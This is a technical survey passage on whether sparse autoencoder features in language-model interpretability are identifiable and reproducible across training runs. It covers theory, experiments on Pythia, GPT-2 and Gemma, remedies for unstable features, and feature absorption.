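Some methods try to recover the hidden factors that generated the data, such as the size and brightness of an object in an image. A common assumption is that the factors are statistically independent. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that independence alone is not enough to identify the factors. Given two or more independent factors with continuous distributions, infinitely many alternative sets of factors are also independent and have the same distribution. Changing one original factor changes every factor in an alternative set, yet both sets can generate the same data.

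The proof extends the problem with the square. If two independent factors follow the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), their joint distribution looks the same from every angle, so any rotation gives two new independent factors. For other distributions, the proof converts each factor to a normal scale, rotates the factors, and converts them back.

Suppose size and brightness are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the rotation is 45 degrees. An object with size 0.5 and brightness 0.5 has new factors of 0.5 and 0.5. If its size increases to 0.84 and its brightness stays the same, both new factors rise to 0.76. A method that receives only the images cannot tell which pair of factors produced them.

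The theorem allows the factors to combine in any way. Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes instead that the data are weighted sums of the factors. Locatello and colleagues note that, under this assumption, independent factors are identifiable if they are not normally distributed.

The corners of the square fit this assumption because each coordinate is an independent coin flip between +1 and −1. After a 45-degree rotation, every corner has exactly one coordinate equal to zero, so the coordinates are no longer independent. Assuming independence therefore selects the horizontal and vertical axes, where PCA had a tie. Sparse coding selects the diagonals, as it did for the rectangle. Both answers are identifiable, but they cannot both be the factors that generated the corners, and we cannot tell from the four points which assumption is correct.

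Locatello and colleagues also ran an experiment, training more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few noisy numbers and then rebuild it. They used seven image datasets with known factors, six training objectives designed to separate the factors, six settings of each objective and 50 random seeds. They scored how well the numbers in each model corresponded to single factors.

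On average, the choice of objective explained 37% of the variance in these scores. The objective and its setting together explained 59%, and the seed explained the remaining 41%. Measures that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, did not reliably identify the good runs. Settings that scored well on one dataset did at least as well as a random choice on another only 59.3% of the time. There was also no clear evidence that better-separated factors let a classifier learn from fewer examples. Since the models did not separate the factors reliably, this is weak evidence about what well-separated factors could do.

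The theorem concerns arbitrary data. As *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out, it does not account for real-world structure that might lead a particular model to the true factors. The large effect of the seed suggests that the models in the experiment did not consistently benefit from such structure.

### Extra information that fixes the factors

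Locatello and colleagues recommend moving beyond single, unlabelled observations, for example to data with time structure, known groupings or interaction. This helps because single observations may not determine the factors. If two factors, a and b, are independent and standard normal, every rotation of them fits single observations equally well.

Suppose first that the data form a sequence in which a changes slowly and b changes quickly. The correlation between one step and the next is 0.9 for a and 0.1 for b. If we rotate a and b by 45 degrees, the new factors are still independent at any one moment, but each has a correlation of 0.4 with the other at the next step. Requiring independence across time rules out this rotation and leaves only the original factors. This requirement would not help if a and b changed at the same speed.

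An auxiliary variable, an extra observed quantity that affects the factors, can also let the data determine the factors. If the images come from two cameras, and factor a has a variance of 1 with the first camera and 4 with the second, then the rotated factors are uncorrelated for the first camera but have a correlation of 0.6 for the second. Only the original factors are uncorrelated for both cameras.

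Interventions supply pairs of observations from before and after a change. If an intervention increases a by 1 and leaves b unchanged, both rotated factors change by about 0.7 in magnitude. Assuming that each intervention affects a single factor is therefore enough to identify a and b, even if nobody records which one changed.

Labels work more directly, since a few known values of a factor rule out most rotations. With unrestricted nonlinear mixing, however, some distorted factors will match any finite set of labels and be wrong on other data, so labels help only if the complexity of the representation is also limited. Nonlinear mixing also requires stronger conditions in the other cases, although Locatello and colleagues point to identifiability results that use time structure.

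A standard SAE uses none of this extra information. It treats each activation separately, even though the order of tokens in a text is meaningful. Its features therefore have to be identifiable from sparsity alone.

### One dictionary with several codes

In sparse coding, a second ambiguity can remain even after the dictionary is fixed. For example, a dictionary might contain the four features (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1), left unnormalized to keep the numbers simple. The point (3, 1) is 3 times the first plus the second, and also 2 times the third plus the fourth. Both codes are exact and use two features, but they share no features.

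Other codes exist, because any two of these features span the plane. A penalty on the summed strengths would select a single code, but would not show that it is the right one. With all features rescaled to length 1, the first code has a total strength of 4 and the second about 4.2, while a third code, which combines (1, 0) and (1, 1), has the lowest total, about 3.4.

Codes with at most k active features are unique if every set of 2k features is linearly independent, meaning no feature in the set is a weighted sum of the others. If two different codes gave the same point, their difference would be a combination of at most 2k features that sums to zero, which independence rules out. In the plane, any three features are dependent, so the condition fails for k = 2. It holds for k = 1 because no two of the four features lie on the same line.

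Real reconstructions have errors, so near-dependence matters too. The restricted isometry property (RIP) rules it out by requiring that sparse codes keep roughly their length when the dictionary turns them into activations:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

Suppose a dictionary D satisfies ‖Dz‖² ≥ (1 − δ)‖z‖², with δ < 1, for every z with at most 2k active features. If two codes with k active features each reconstruct the same point to within ε, they differ by at most 2ε/√(1 − δ), so small reconstruction errors allow only small differences between the codes.

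Checking the property is another matter. A dictionary of 4,096 features has more than 10⁹⁶ possible combinations of 40.

### Sparse autoencoders designed to be identifiable

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, apply these ideas to SAEs. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if, with unlimited data, any two independent training runs give approximately the same dictionary and the same sparse codes, after reordering the features and flipping signs where necessary. This definition needs no assumption about the true features, so researchers can test it on real networks. Agreement between runs is also necessary for finding true features, because two runs that disagree cannot both be right.

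Their impossibility theorem shows that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable activations. They construct a dictionary for which, given any encoder, another encoder reconstructs equally well but activates different features on some inputs. The construction resembles the example in which two features along the axes of a plane can be replaced by two slanted ones in the same plane. The theorem proves that such dictionaries exist, but experiments are needed to determine how common they are.

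To get a positive result, Nelson and colleagues replace RIP with a condition that depends on the data. Their approximate version has to hold only for combinations that come from pairs of codes the SAE produces. They prove that if two SAEs satisfy it, have small reconstruction errors and produce varied enough codes, then their dictionaries and codes nearly match. Varied enough means, among other things, that no two features always occur together.

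The proof treats the activations that share a set of active features as a flat patch. Two accurate SAEs must have nearly the same patches. Where two patches share exactly one feature, they intersect in the line along that feature, so matching the intersections also matches the features. While formalising the argument in the proof checker Lean, the researchers found that their original diversity assumption was too weak and corrected it. Lean now checks the central argument, but not the step that derives its diversity condition from the distribution of the data.

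The guarantee requires very accurate SAEs. With 40 active features and activations scaled to length 1, the stated bound can hold only if every reconstruction error is below about 0.007, even in the most favourable case. In the experiments on Pythia-160M activations, the squared errors averaged 0.15 to 0.18, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.4. The theorem therefore does not cover the SAEs trained in these experiments, although it motivates their design.

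The identifiable SAE (iSAE) makes two changes to the TopK design. First, it keeps the k strengths that are largest in absolute value, so a feature can have a negative strength and the dictionary does not need separate features for opposite directions. This change on its own is called AbsTopK. Second, it adds a training penalty for overlap between features that are likely to be active together. A further version, iSAE-ME, refines its code over five steps instead of computing it in one.

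The penalty takes the eigenvalues of the matrix of overlaps between the features in a set and averages their squared distances from 1. It is 0 for two perpendicular features, 0.5 for two at 45 degrees and 1 for all four features in the plane (at length 1). On Pythia-160M, the penalty lowered this average from 0.183 to 0.114. But the approximate RIP depends on the worst eigenvalue, not the average. For a set of 80 features, an average of 0.114 allows up to eight eigenvalues of zero, and even one would violate the condition.

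Nelson and colleagues trained each version several times with 4,096 features, 40 of them active per input. They used two kinds of synthetic data with known features, and activations from Pythia-160M and the vision model DINOv2. They matched the features of two runs one to one, then measured the overlap between codes, which is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

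| Version | Synthetic, random directions | Synthetic, clustered directions | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.149 | 0.398 | 0.519 |
| AbsTopK | 0.487 | 0.393 | 0.631 | 0.524 |
| iSAE | 0.487 | 0.497 | 0.526 | 0.585 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.997 | 0.873 | 0.375 | 0.356 |

On synthetic data with random directions, iSAE-ME was almost perfectly reproducible. But these data suit the new design, because the true strengths are negative half the time and TopK would need twice as many features to represent them.

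The results on real activations are mixed. On Pythia-160M, allowing negative strengths raised the overlap from 0.398 to 0.631, or from roughly 23 to 31 shared features out of 40. Adding the penalty then reduced the overlap on Pythia-160M but helped on DINOv2. In both networks, iSAE-ME had the lowest reconstruction error and the least reproducible codes, so accurate reconstruction does not guarantee reproducible codes. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining problem is mostly optimisation.

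To separate the dictionary's contribution from the encoder's, they also computed codes with a classical sparse coding algorithm. On the synthetic data with random directions, this raised the overlap for AbsTopK from 0.487 to 0.914, so the dictionaries were good and the simple encoder had limited the overlap. On Pythia-160M, it lowered the overlap from 0.631 to 0.398. Perhaps the real dictionaries permit several codes of similar quality, and the trained encoders produce the same one more consistently than the classical algorithm does.

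Greater stability did not make the features more useful. Classifiers given a few features from each version identified known properties of the text with an accuracy of about 0.91 on Pythia-160M. In a test of removing misleading correlations from a classifier, ordinary TopK scored 0.381, while AbsTopK, which had the most stable codes, scored 0.330. Nelson and colleagues note that the test may favour TopK because it works by setting features to zero, and zero means "absent" more clearly when strengths cannot be negative.

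### When sparse autoencoders recover the true features

Reproducible features could still be the wrong ones. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied when an SAE recovers the features that generated its data. The paper assumed a network that adds up true features along overlapping directions, and an SAE whose encoder and decoder share one matrix. If the directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, as in the toy models of superposition, the true directions are an optimal solution for the SAE, but it can still get the features' strengths wrong.

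In one example, three features have strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the last two point in opposite directions. Those two mostly cancel, so the SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The second feature, which was the strongest, appears weaker than the first, and the third is not detected. In another example, three features point 120 degrees apart, and the SAE turns strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 into 0.3, 0 and 0.

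A better encoder would only partly solve the second problem. The three directions add up to zero, so increasing all three strengths by the same amount leaves the activation unchanged. Strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 therefore produce the same activation as 0.4, 0.2 and 0. A more powerful method could find the second set, which is sparser and reconstructs the activation exactly. But no method could recover the first set from the activation alone, because the activation doesn't contain the information that distinguishes the two sets.

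Cui and colleagues prove that the features are fully recovered in the limit of extreme sparsity, where at most one feature is active at a time and so features cannot cancel each other. They also propose giving less weight to reconstruction errors in dimensions where more features mix. On Pythia-160M, this raised interpretability scores by an average of 3.8 percentage points. Since such scores are also high for random networks, the gain is weak evidence that the SAE came closer to the true features.

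Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) show in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* that an SAE can reach zero reconstruction error without recovering any true feature. Suppose, as a small example, that the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and only one is active at a time. An SAE with the features (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) can write the first as half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1), and the second as half of (1, 1) plus half of (−1, 1). A linear encoder with a ReLU computes these strengths exactly. This solution needs two active features at a time, so a limit of one would exclude it. A researcher who sets the limit, k, too high may therefore get features that reconstruct the data exactly but don't match the true ones.

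Training can also get stuck before it reaches zero error. Tang and colleagues describe an SAE in which one learned feature responds to both true features and the other never activates. Changing only the encoder or only the decoder does not reduce the error, as long as the same features stay active. In an experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, restarting inactive features during training lowered the final error, which fits this explanation.

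Their theory replaces the training loss with an approximation that counts only inputs with a single active feature. This works if each of n features is active with a probability of at most 1/n, which means an average of at most one active feature per input. Their synthetic benchmark has 1,000 features, each active 1% of the time, so an input has about ten active features on average. The formal results therefore do not carry over directly to the benchmark, let alone to language models.

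On that benchmark, an ordinary TopK SAE recovered 84.9% of the true features, with a match requiring similarity above 0.95. Training thus found a mostly good solution even though bad solutions with zero error existed. A ReLU version recovered none at that threshold. Tang and colleagues then used feature anchoring, which pulls some of the SAE's features towards directions known in advance. With anchoring, the TopK SAE recovered 87.6% of the remaining features and the ReLU SAE still recovered none, so the type of SAE mattered far more than the anchors.

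Anchoring had a larger effect on image representations from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. The true features of these representations are unknown, so Tang and colleagues used the average representation of each labelled image class as a stand-in. Using 30 of these averages as anchors raised the mean similarity between a class average and its best-matching feature from 0.517 to 0.851 for TopK. Part of this gain may come from similarity among the class averages, since a feature anchored to one would then also be similar to many others.

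## How much sparse-autoencoder features change between training runs

An SAE starts from random weights, so researchers can test its stability by retraining it with another seed and comparing the two sets of features. In published comparisons, the share of features that recur ranges from under 2% to over 90%. This spread comes partly from differences between the SAEs and partly from how researchers measure agreement.

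### How to compare two dictionaries

The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so researchers calculate the cosine similarity between every feature in one dictionary and every feature in the other. For directions u and v of length 1, the cosine similarity is u · v. Researchers then need a rule for pairing the features.

The simplest rule pairs each feature with its nearest match in the other dictionary. Hungarian matching instead pairs features one-to-one in the way that maximizes total similarity.

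Suppose run A has features at 0° and 30° in a plane, and run B has features at 15° and 90°. Both of A's features are 15° from B's first feature, so nearest matching gives each a cosine of 0.97, and all of A seems to recur in B. Hungarian matching can use each feature only once, so it pairs 0° with 15° and 30° with 90°. The second pair has a cosine of 0.5, so only half of A recurs. Nearest matching can hide the fact that one run has two features where the other has one, and Hungarian matching can count a direction as missing when the other run does contain it. In practice the choice makes little difference. When Gerasimov and colleagues tried both rules, the two sets of matched features overlapped by 98%.

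Most researchers count two features as the same if their cosine is at least 0.7. This is a loose standard, since the features can be 45.6° apart, with about half of each one's squared length perpendicular to the other. Two perpendicular features from different runs can even match the same feature in a third run. Averaging the cosines avoids a cutoff but doesn't show how they are spread. An average of 0.8 could mean that every pair has a cosine of 0.8, or that three quarters of the pairs are identical and the rest have a cosine of 0.2. With the 0.7 cutoff, 100% of pairs would match in the first case and 75% in the second.

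Random directions also agree to some extent. In d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√d, and the best match among n random candidates reaches roughly √(2 ln n / d). For 32,768 features in 768 dimensions, that is about 0.16, so chance cannot explain a match at 0.7. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* by randomly rotating one dictionary, which preserves the angles between its features but breaks any relation to the other dictionary. After the rotation, no feature had a match above 0.7.

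Chance similarity matters more when scores are averaged and when the space has few dimensions. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports an average nearest-match cosine of 0.73 in 128 dimensions. That is only 2.44 times the chance level, which implies a chance level of about 0.30.

### Runs that share less than half their features

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both, so only the seed differed. They then ran Hungarian matching twice, once on the encoder's templates and once on the decoder's directions. They counted a feature as shared only if both matchings chose the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. SAEs with about 131,000 features on the larger Llama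 3 8B shared only 30%.

They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. On average, about 35% of a run's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight runs. If every feature had the same 42% chance of recurring in another run, only about 1% (0.58⁸) would be missing from all eight, so features must differ greatly in how reproducible they are. The share without a counterpart fell slowly as runs were added. The best-fitting curve levels off above zero, so some features may never recur.

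Features that recurred in more runs had better labels on average, but some features that appeared in only one run were also easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity with an accuracy of 0.865. The feature matched to it in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 and responded to characters embedded in longer words. A single run can therefore lack interpretable features that appear in another.

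Paulo and Belrose found that features overlapped less between runs when dictionaries were wider or had more active features per token. Longer training increased the overlap, and ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK ones. Earlier studies of GPT-2 reported that over 90% of features recur, but they used smaller dictionaries and the ReLU design. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to the training loss, which has many local optima, and suggest that the abrupt cutoff in TopK may make this worse.

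A shared seed can also make agreement look better than it is. Other researchers had matched features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, using a public collection of SAEs. The team behind the collection told Paulo and Belrose that all its SAEs started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose think the successful matching probably depended on this.

### A consistency score of 0.8

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that high consistency is achievable. Their score is the average similarity of decoder directions after Hungarian matching:

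score = (1/n) Σ |cos(aᵢ, bᵢ)|

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two features in pair i, and n is the number of pairs. The score uses neither a threshold nor the encoder. TopK SAEs scored 0.82 on Pythia-160M and 0.79 on Gemma-2-2B.

This measure is more lenient than Paulo and Belrose's because a partial match still adds to the average. But the measure alone can't explain the difference. In Paulo and Belrose's data, the average cosine was 0.72 even among pairs where the encoder and decoder matchings agreed, and 0.33 among the rest, so the average for the whole dictionary was below 0.82.

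The SAEs also differed. On Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues used half as many features as Paulo and Belrose and took activations from the residual stream. They also tried several sparsity settings for each design and kept the one with the highest consistency score. For TopK this was 20 active features, the sparsest setting they tried. Paulo and Belrose's own tests found that smaller dictionaries and sparser codes both increase overlap. However, Paulo and Belrose trained on 16 times as many tokens, which should have increased overlap in their SAEs. Choosing the most consistent setting is a fair way to show what is possible, but the result is weak evidence about dictionaries that researchers tuned for other purposes.

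The two papers also rank the designs differently. In Song and colleagues' tests on Pythia-160M, the standard ReLU SAE was the least consistent, with a score of 0.47, probably because many of its features were rarely or never active. Such features get little training, so their directions stay partly random and lower the average. Gerasimov and colleagues found ReLU more stable than TopK, and their ReLU SAEs had almost no unstable features. The ranking may therefore depend on how well each training procedure keeps features active.

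Song and colleagues also tested their score on synthetic data with known features. In one test, TopK matched the true features with a score of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for the ReLU design. But the data had only 8 dimensions, and by a rough calculation random directions would score more than 0.5 there. In another test, the SAE had 160 features to represent 80 true ones. The learned dictionaries scored 0.95 against the true features but only 0.77 against each other. An SAE with spare capacity can learn several good versions of one true feature, and different runs learn different versions. Disagreement between runs therefore does not always mean that they failed to find the true features.

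### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

Estimating how often a particular feature would return takes more than two runs. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, each with 16,384 features, 64 of them active per token. For each feature in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is also the expected share of one run's features that appear in another, so it can be compared with the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found, although Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder to agree.

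Gerasimov and colleagues called a sparse-autoencoder feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other training runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. By these definitions, about 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much each group matters by removing features from the sparse codes. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. Even so, removing unstable features barely changed the explained variance, while removing stable ones reduced it considerably. They then replaced GPT-2's original activations with the reconstructions from these reduced codes. GPT-2's next-token predictions also worsened much more without the stable features. These results are averages over many tokens and features, so they could hide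 a few unstable features that are important in rare cases.

The automatic labels of stable and unstable features also differed. Unstable features tended to respond to spelling, such as words starting with "Tor" or containing "cran", while stable ones more often responded to phrases such as "no longer" or "so as to". The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the labels for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. Given only the labels, the language model GPT-5 told the two groups apart with 88% accuracy on a balanced test set of 100 features.

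Stability also distinguishes trained models from random ones, which label scores failed to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, many features still had good labels, as Heap and colleagues had found for other models, but the share that was stable across training runs collapsed. Reconstruction scores may not reveal unstable features either. Korznikov and colleagues' random baselines scored 0.79 on reconstruction, compared with 0.85 for fully trained SAEs.

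### Unstable features in a stable subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that unstable features are different ways of dividing the same region of activation space, rather than noise. They compared the effective rank of the unstable features with that of an equal number of stable ones. Effective rank is roughly the number of dimensions over which a group's directions spread. In GPT-2, whose activations have 768 dimensions, it was about 450 to 500 for the unstable features and about 620 for the stable ones.

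The main subspace of one run's unstable features also fitted the unstable features of other runs well. This is only modest evidence by itself, because a subspace this large would capture about 60% of the squared length of a random direction. But a classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their directions in one dictionary worked almost as well on another. This suggests that unstable features lie in a particular region that is similar in every run.

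A synthetic experiment showed how SAE features could change between training runs. The data had 32 dimensions and 100 true features, of which 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but their features for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Even so, the subspaces they learned for the plane were more similar between runs than expected by chance. The SAEs could find the plane but learn different directions within it, as can happen when PCA is run on two variables with equal variance. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real model.

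### Longer training and more data

Reconstruction usually stops improving long before the features become consistent between runs. In Liu's study of a small transformer that performed arithmetic modulo 113, the SAE's reconstruction error levelled off by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data), but the similarity between runs kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. In experiments with limited computing power, *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* found that reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity of the dictionaries was still within 1.5% of chance. Longer training made the feature directions more similar, but agreement about when features were active improved more slowly.

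High similarity early in training can also be misleading. In Liu's experiment, restarting inactive features raised similarity to 0.888 at epoch 10, but similarity later fell below that of runs without restarts.

The amount of training data also affects how many features two SAEs share. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with small amounts of data and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens, using Paulo and Belrose's criterion for shared features. For BatchTopK, a variant that sets the number of active features per batch instead of per token, 2% of features matched at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference SAE's at 25 million.

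Even these low figures may overstate agreement between seeds. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the matching features have the same index in both dictionaries. With thousands of features, this would be very unlikely by chance, so the SAEs probably started from the same weights.

More training does not remove all the instability. Gerasimov and colleagues trained their GPT-2 SAEs on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens, and the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%. Gerasimov and colleagues, Paulo and Belrose, and Lim and colleagues all kept the data in the same order across runs. Lim and colleagues point out that a shared order probably makes the features easier to match, so agreement could be lower if the order varied too.

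### Predicting stability from a single run

Lim and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M with three seeds and three sparsity levels. After 1 billion tokens, 64% of features recurred in both of the other runs when 64 features were active per token. The share was 56% with 128 active features and only 3% with 256. With 256, 69% of the features were never active, but even among those in regular use, only about 16% were stable. The activations have 512 dimensions, so a code with 256 active features is hardly sparse and does little to constrain which features the SAE learns.

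They then tried to predict from a single run which features would recur. The best single predictor was neighbour crowding, a feature's average cosine similarity with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. A randomly chosen stable feature was more crowded than a randomly chosen unstable one 82% of the time. The equivalent figure was 61% for activation frequency and 87% for a classifier that combined six measurements. On the larger Pythia-410M, a classifier trained on Pythia-70M's features worked nearly as well as one trained on Pythia-410M's own.

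Lim and colleagues had expected features in crowded regions to be less stable, because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom to choose directions. Crowded features might also appear stable merely because they have many neighbours that could pass for a match, so the researchers compared when the features were active. The activity of matched features had a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03. The matched features therefore respond to the same text, not just similar text. Crowded features may be more stable because they represent important content, for which every run produces many features.

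Frequency was a weak predictor here, although Song and colleagues found that average similarity between runs rises with frequency, from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most common. The two findings are compatible because nearly all of Song and colleagues' features fell into three middle frequency groups with averages between 0.74 and 0.89, and similarities varied widely within each group. A feature's frequency therefore does little to predict whether that feature will recur.

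### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is a different rule for sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several designs on layer 7 of GPT-2, all with 16,384 features:

| Design | Active features | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
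| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several sparsity levels. Like the ReLU design, it gives up some explained variance for stability. JumpReLU reaches the same explained variance as the least sparse TopK version with a third as many unstable features, but it activates 13 more features per token.

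Using a narrower dictionary reduces instability less reliably than Paulo and Belrose's results suggest. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features, the share of unstable features rose from 6% to 47% in layer 7 of Pythia-160M but fell from 22% to 9% in layer 4 of GPT-2.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026) tried another approach in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, adding a small penalty on the squared weights of TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. Among features that remained in use, the share that recurred between runs rose from under 2% to about 35%. But about 90% of the dictionary fell out of use. With 40 active features per token, only 1,699 of 16,384 features survived, so the number of recurring features rose from at most about 330 to about 600, much less than the percentages suggest. They suspect that much of the benefit comes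 from having a smaller dictionary, but they did not train a small SAE without the penalty for comparison.

They also tested steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations to push the model's text towards the feature's topic. The success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0% with the penalty. However, the 13.0% figure excludes 115 of the 300 features sampled from the penalised SAE because they had no valid label. If those count as failures, the rate is 8%.

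Without the penalty, fewer than 10% of Jedryszek and Crook's features had a decoder match above 0.7 in another run. Lim and colleagues found such matches for 64% of features in the same layer of the same model, using a dictionary half the size. Training length may account for some of the gap. Excluding features that recurred in only one of the other two runs, the share of stable features in Lim and colleagues' runs was 15% after 50 million tokens and 76% after 1 billion. A remedy can therefore look impressive partly because the SAE it improves was unusually unstable.

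Archetypal SAEs restrict the features more directly by tying each one to representative points derived from the training data. Their designers tested them on vision models, but when Gerasimov and colleagues tried them on text, they could not get competitive reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues also changed the training loss to give more weight to directions in which the activations vary little, since unstable features may lie there. This reduced instability but substantially lowered the explained variance.

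Pooling several runs avoids most of this loss. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the features from many SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 features that recurred most often. After brief further training, the dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE, and the average accuracy of its labels rose from 0.818 to 0.850. It did slightly worse in two tests that remove features to change what a classifier can detect. The main drawback is having to train several SAEs to get one dictionary, although a modest number was enough. Some of the selected features drifted towards less reproducible directions during the further training, which suggests that those directions help reconstruction.

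Jedryszek and Crook also mention mutual feature regularisation, which trains several SAEs in parallel and encourages them to learn similar features. This could produce a better dictionary, but agreement between those SAEs would not be independent evidence that the data determine the features. Nelson and colleagues' identifiable SAE avoids this problem because its training runs do not influence one another.

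### A useful decomposition or a stable core

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up activations but does not give a complete list of the features a model uses. Gerasimov and colleagues' results suggest more specifically that a stable core of features accounts for most of the SAE's performance, while the rest of the dictionary varies from run to run. Their 96 runs are good evidence for such a core, particularly since it nearly disappears when the network is random. Paulo and Belrose's data also fit this picture, because far more features were missing from all eight other runs than we would expect if every feature were equally likely to recur.

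But the core depends on the method as well as the network. In the same network, Pythia-70M, raising the number of active features from 64 to 256 shrank the core from 64% of the dictionary to 3%. Experiments that vary only the seed cannot show whether the same core would appear with another sparsity level, design or set of texts. A stable answer can also be wrong. For example, k-means can return the same clusters on every run even when the points are evenly spread and have no real clusters. Stability is therefore a good reason to study a feature further, but it does not establish that the network uses the feature.

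Unstable features still have some structure. They occupy similar subspaces in different runs, and some respond to recognisable patterns, such as the country names in court citations. For many purposes, a researcher could study the stable features individually and treat the unstable ones as a group.

That would not be enough for Elhage and colleagues' safety proposal, which requires a complete list of features. A feature involved in deception might rarely be active, and the rarest features were the least consistent in Song and colleagues' data. An auditor who finds no such feature in one dictionary could still find one by training another on the same activations.

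## How finely features divide concepts

Retraining an SAE with a larger dictionary also changes how much each feature covers. In Bricken and colleagues' work, one feature was active on base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, it underwent what is called feature splitting and was replaced by three features: one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes plain text.

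Splitting need not be a problem, because several narrow features can cover a broad concept together. People also have both a concept of dogs and a narrower concept of poodles. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one feature in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B that responded to words starting with a lowercase "l" and another that responded to a capital "L". A researcher who finds both can still detect every word that starts with the letter. A problem arises when a feature seems to cover a concept but misses some of its instances.

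### Why sparsity rewards absorption

In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some of its instances because a more specific feature's direction already includes the general one. Suppose a network represents two properties of a word along perpendicular directions. Starting with L adds (1, 0) to the activation, and being the word "lion" adds (0, 1). The activation is then (1, 0) for "ladder" and (1, 1) for "lion".

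A dictionary with the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuilds "lion" exactly, with two active features whose strengths add up to 2. A second dictionary keeps (1, 0) for "starts with L" but changes the "lion" feature to (0.71, 0.71), which is (1, 1) scaled to length 1. It also rebuilds "lion" exactly, but with a single feature of strength 1.41. Neither dictionary makes any error, so the second is better under the training objective because its sparsity penalty is lower. The encoder only has to keep the "starts with L" feature inactive on "lion", and the template (1, −1) does this because it gives 1 for "ladder" and 0 for "lion".

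The network's activation for "lion" is still (1, 1), and a probe can still read the first letter from it. But reasoning from the list of active features will lead to mistakes. A program that files a word under L whenever the "starts with L" feature is active will file "ladder" and "lemon" but leave out "lion". Interventions on the features are unreliable too. Setting "starts with L" to zero doesn't change "lion", and setting the "lion" feature to zero also removes the information about its first letter.

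Chanin and colleagues proved that, in this kind of hierarchy, the summed strengths fall steadily as the specific feature absorbs more of the general one, while reconstruction stays perfect. Their proof allows the absorbing direction to grow longer, but absorption also lowers the sum in the fixed-length example above. They also trained small SAEs on artificial data with four properties. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one property occurred only with another.

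The effect also occurs when the hierarchy is imperfect. In another run, the specific property occurred with the general one 95% of the time. The general feature had a strength of 0.67 when both properties were present and 1.00 when only the general property was present.

### Absorption in language models

Real SAEs behave the same way. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that asked for the first letter of a word, and studied its activations with Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs. One feature in layer 3 looked like a detector for words starting with S. It was active on most such words but not on "short", which activated a feature for variants of "short" instead.

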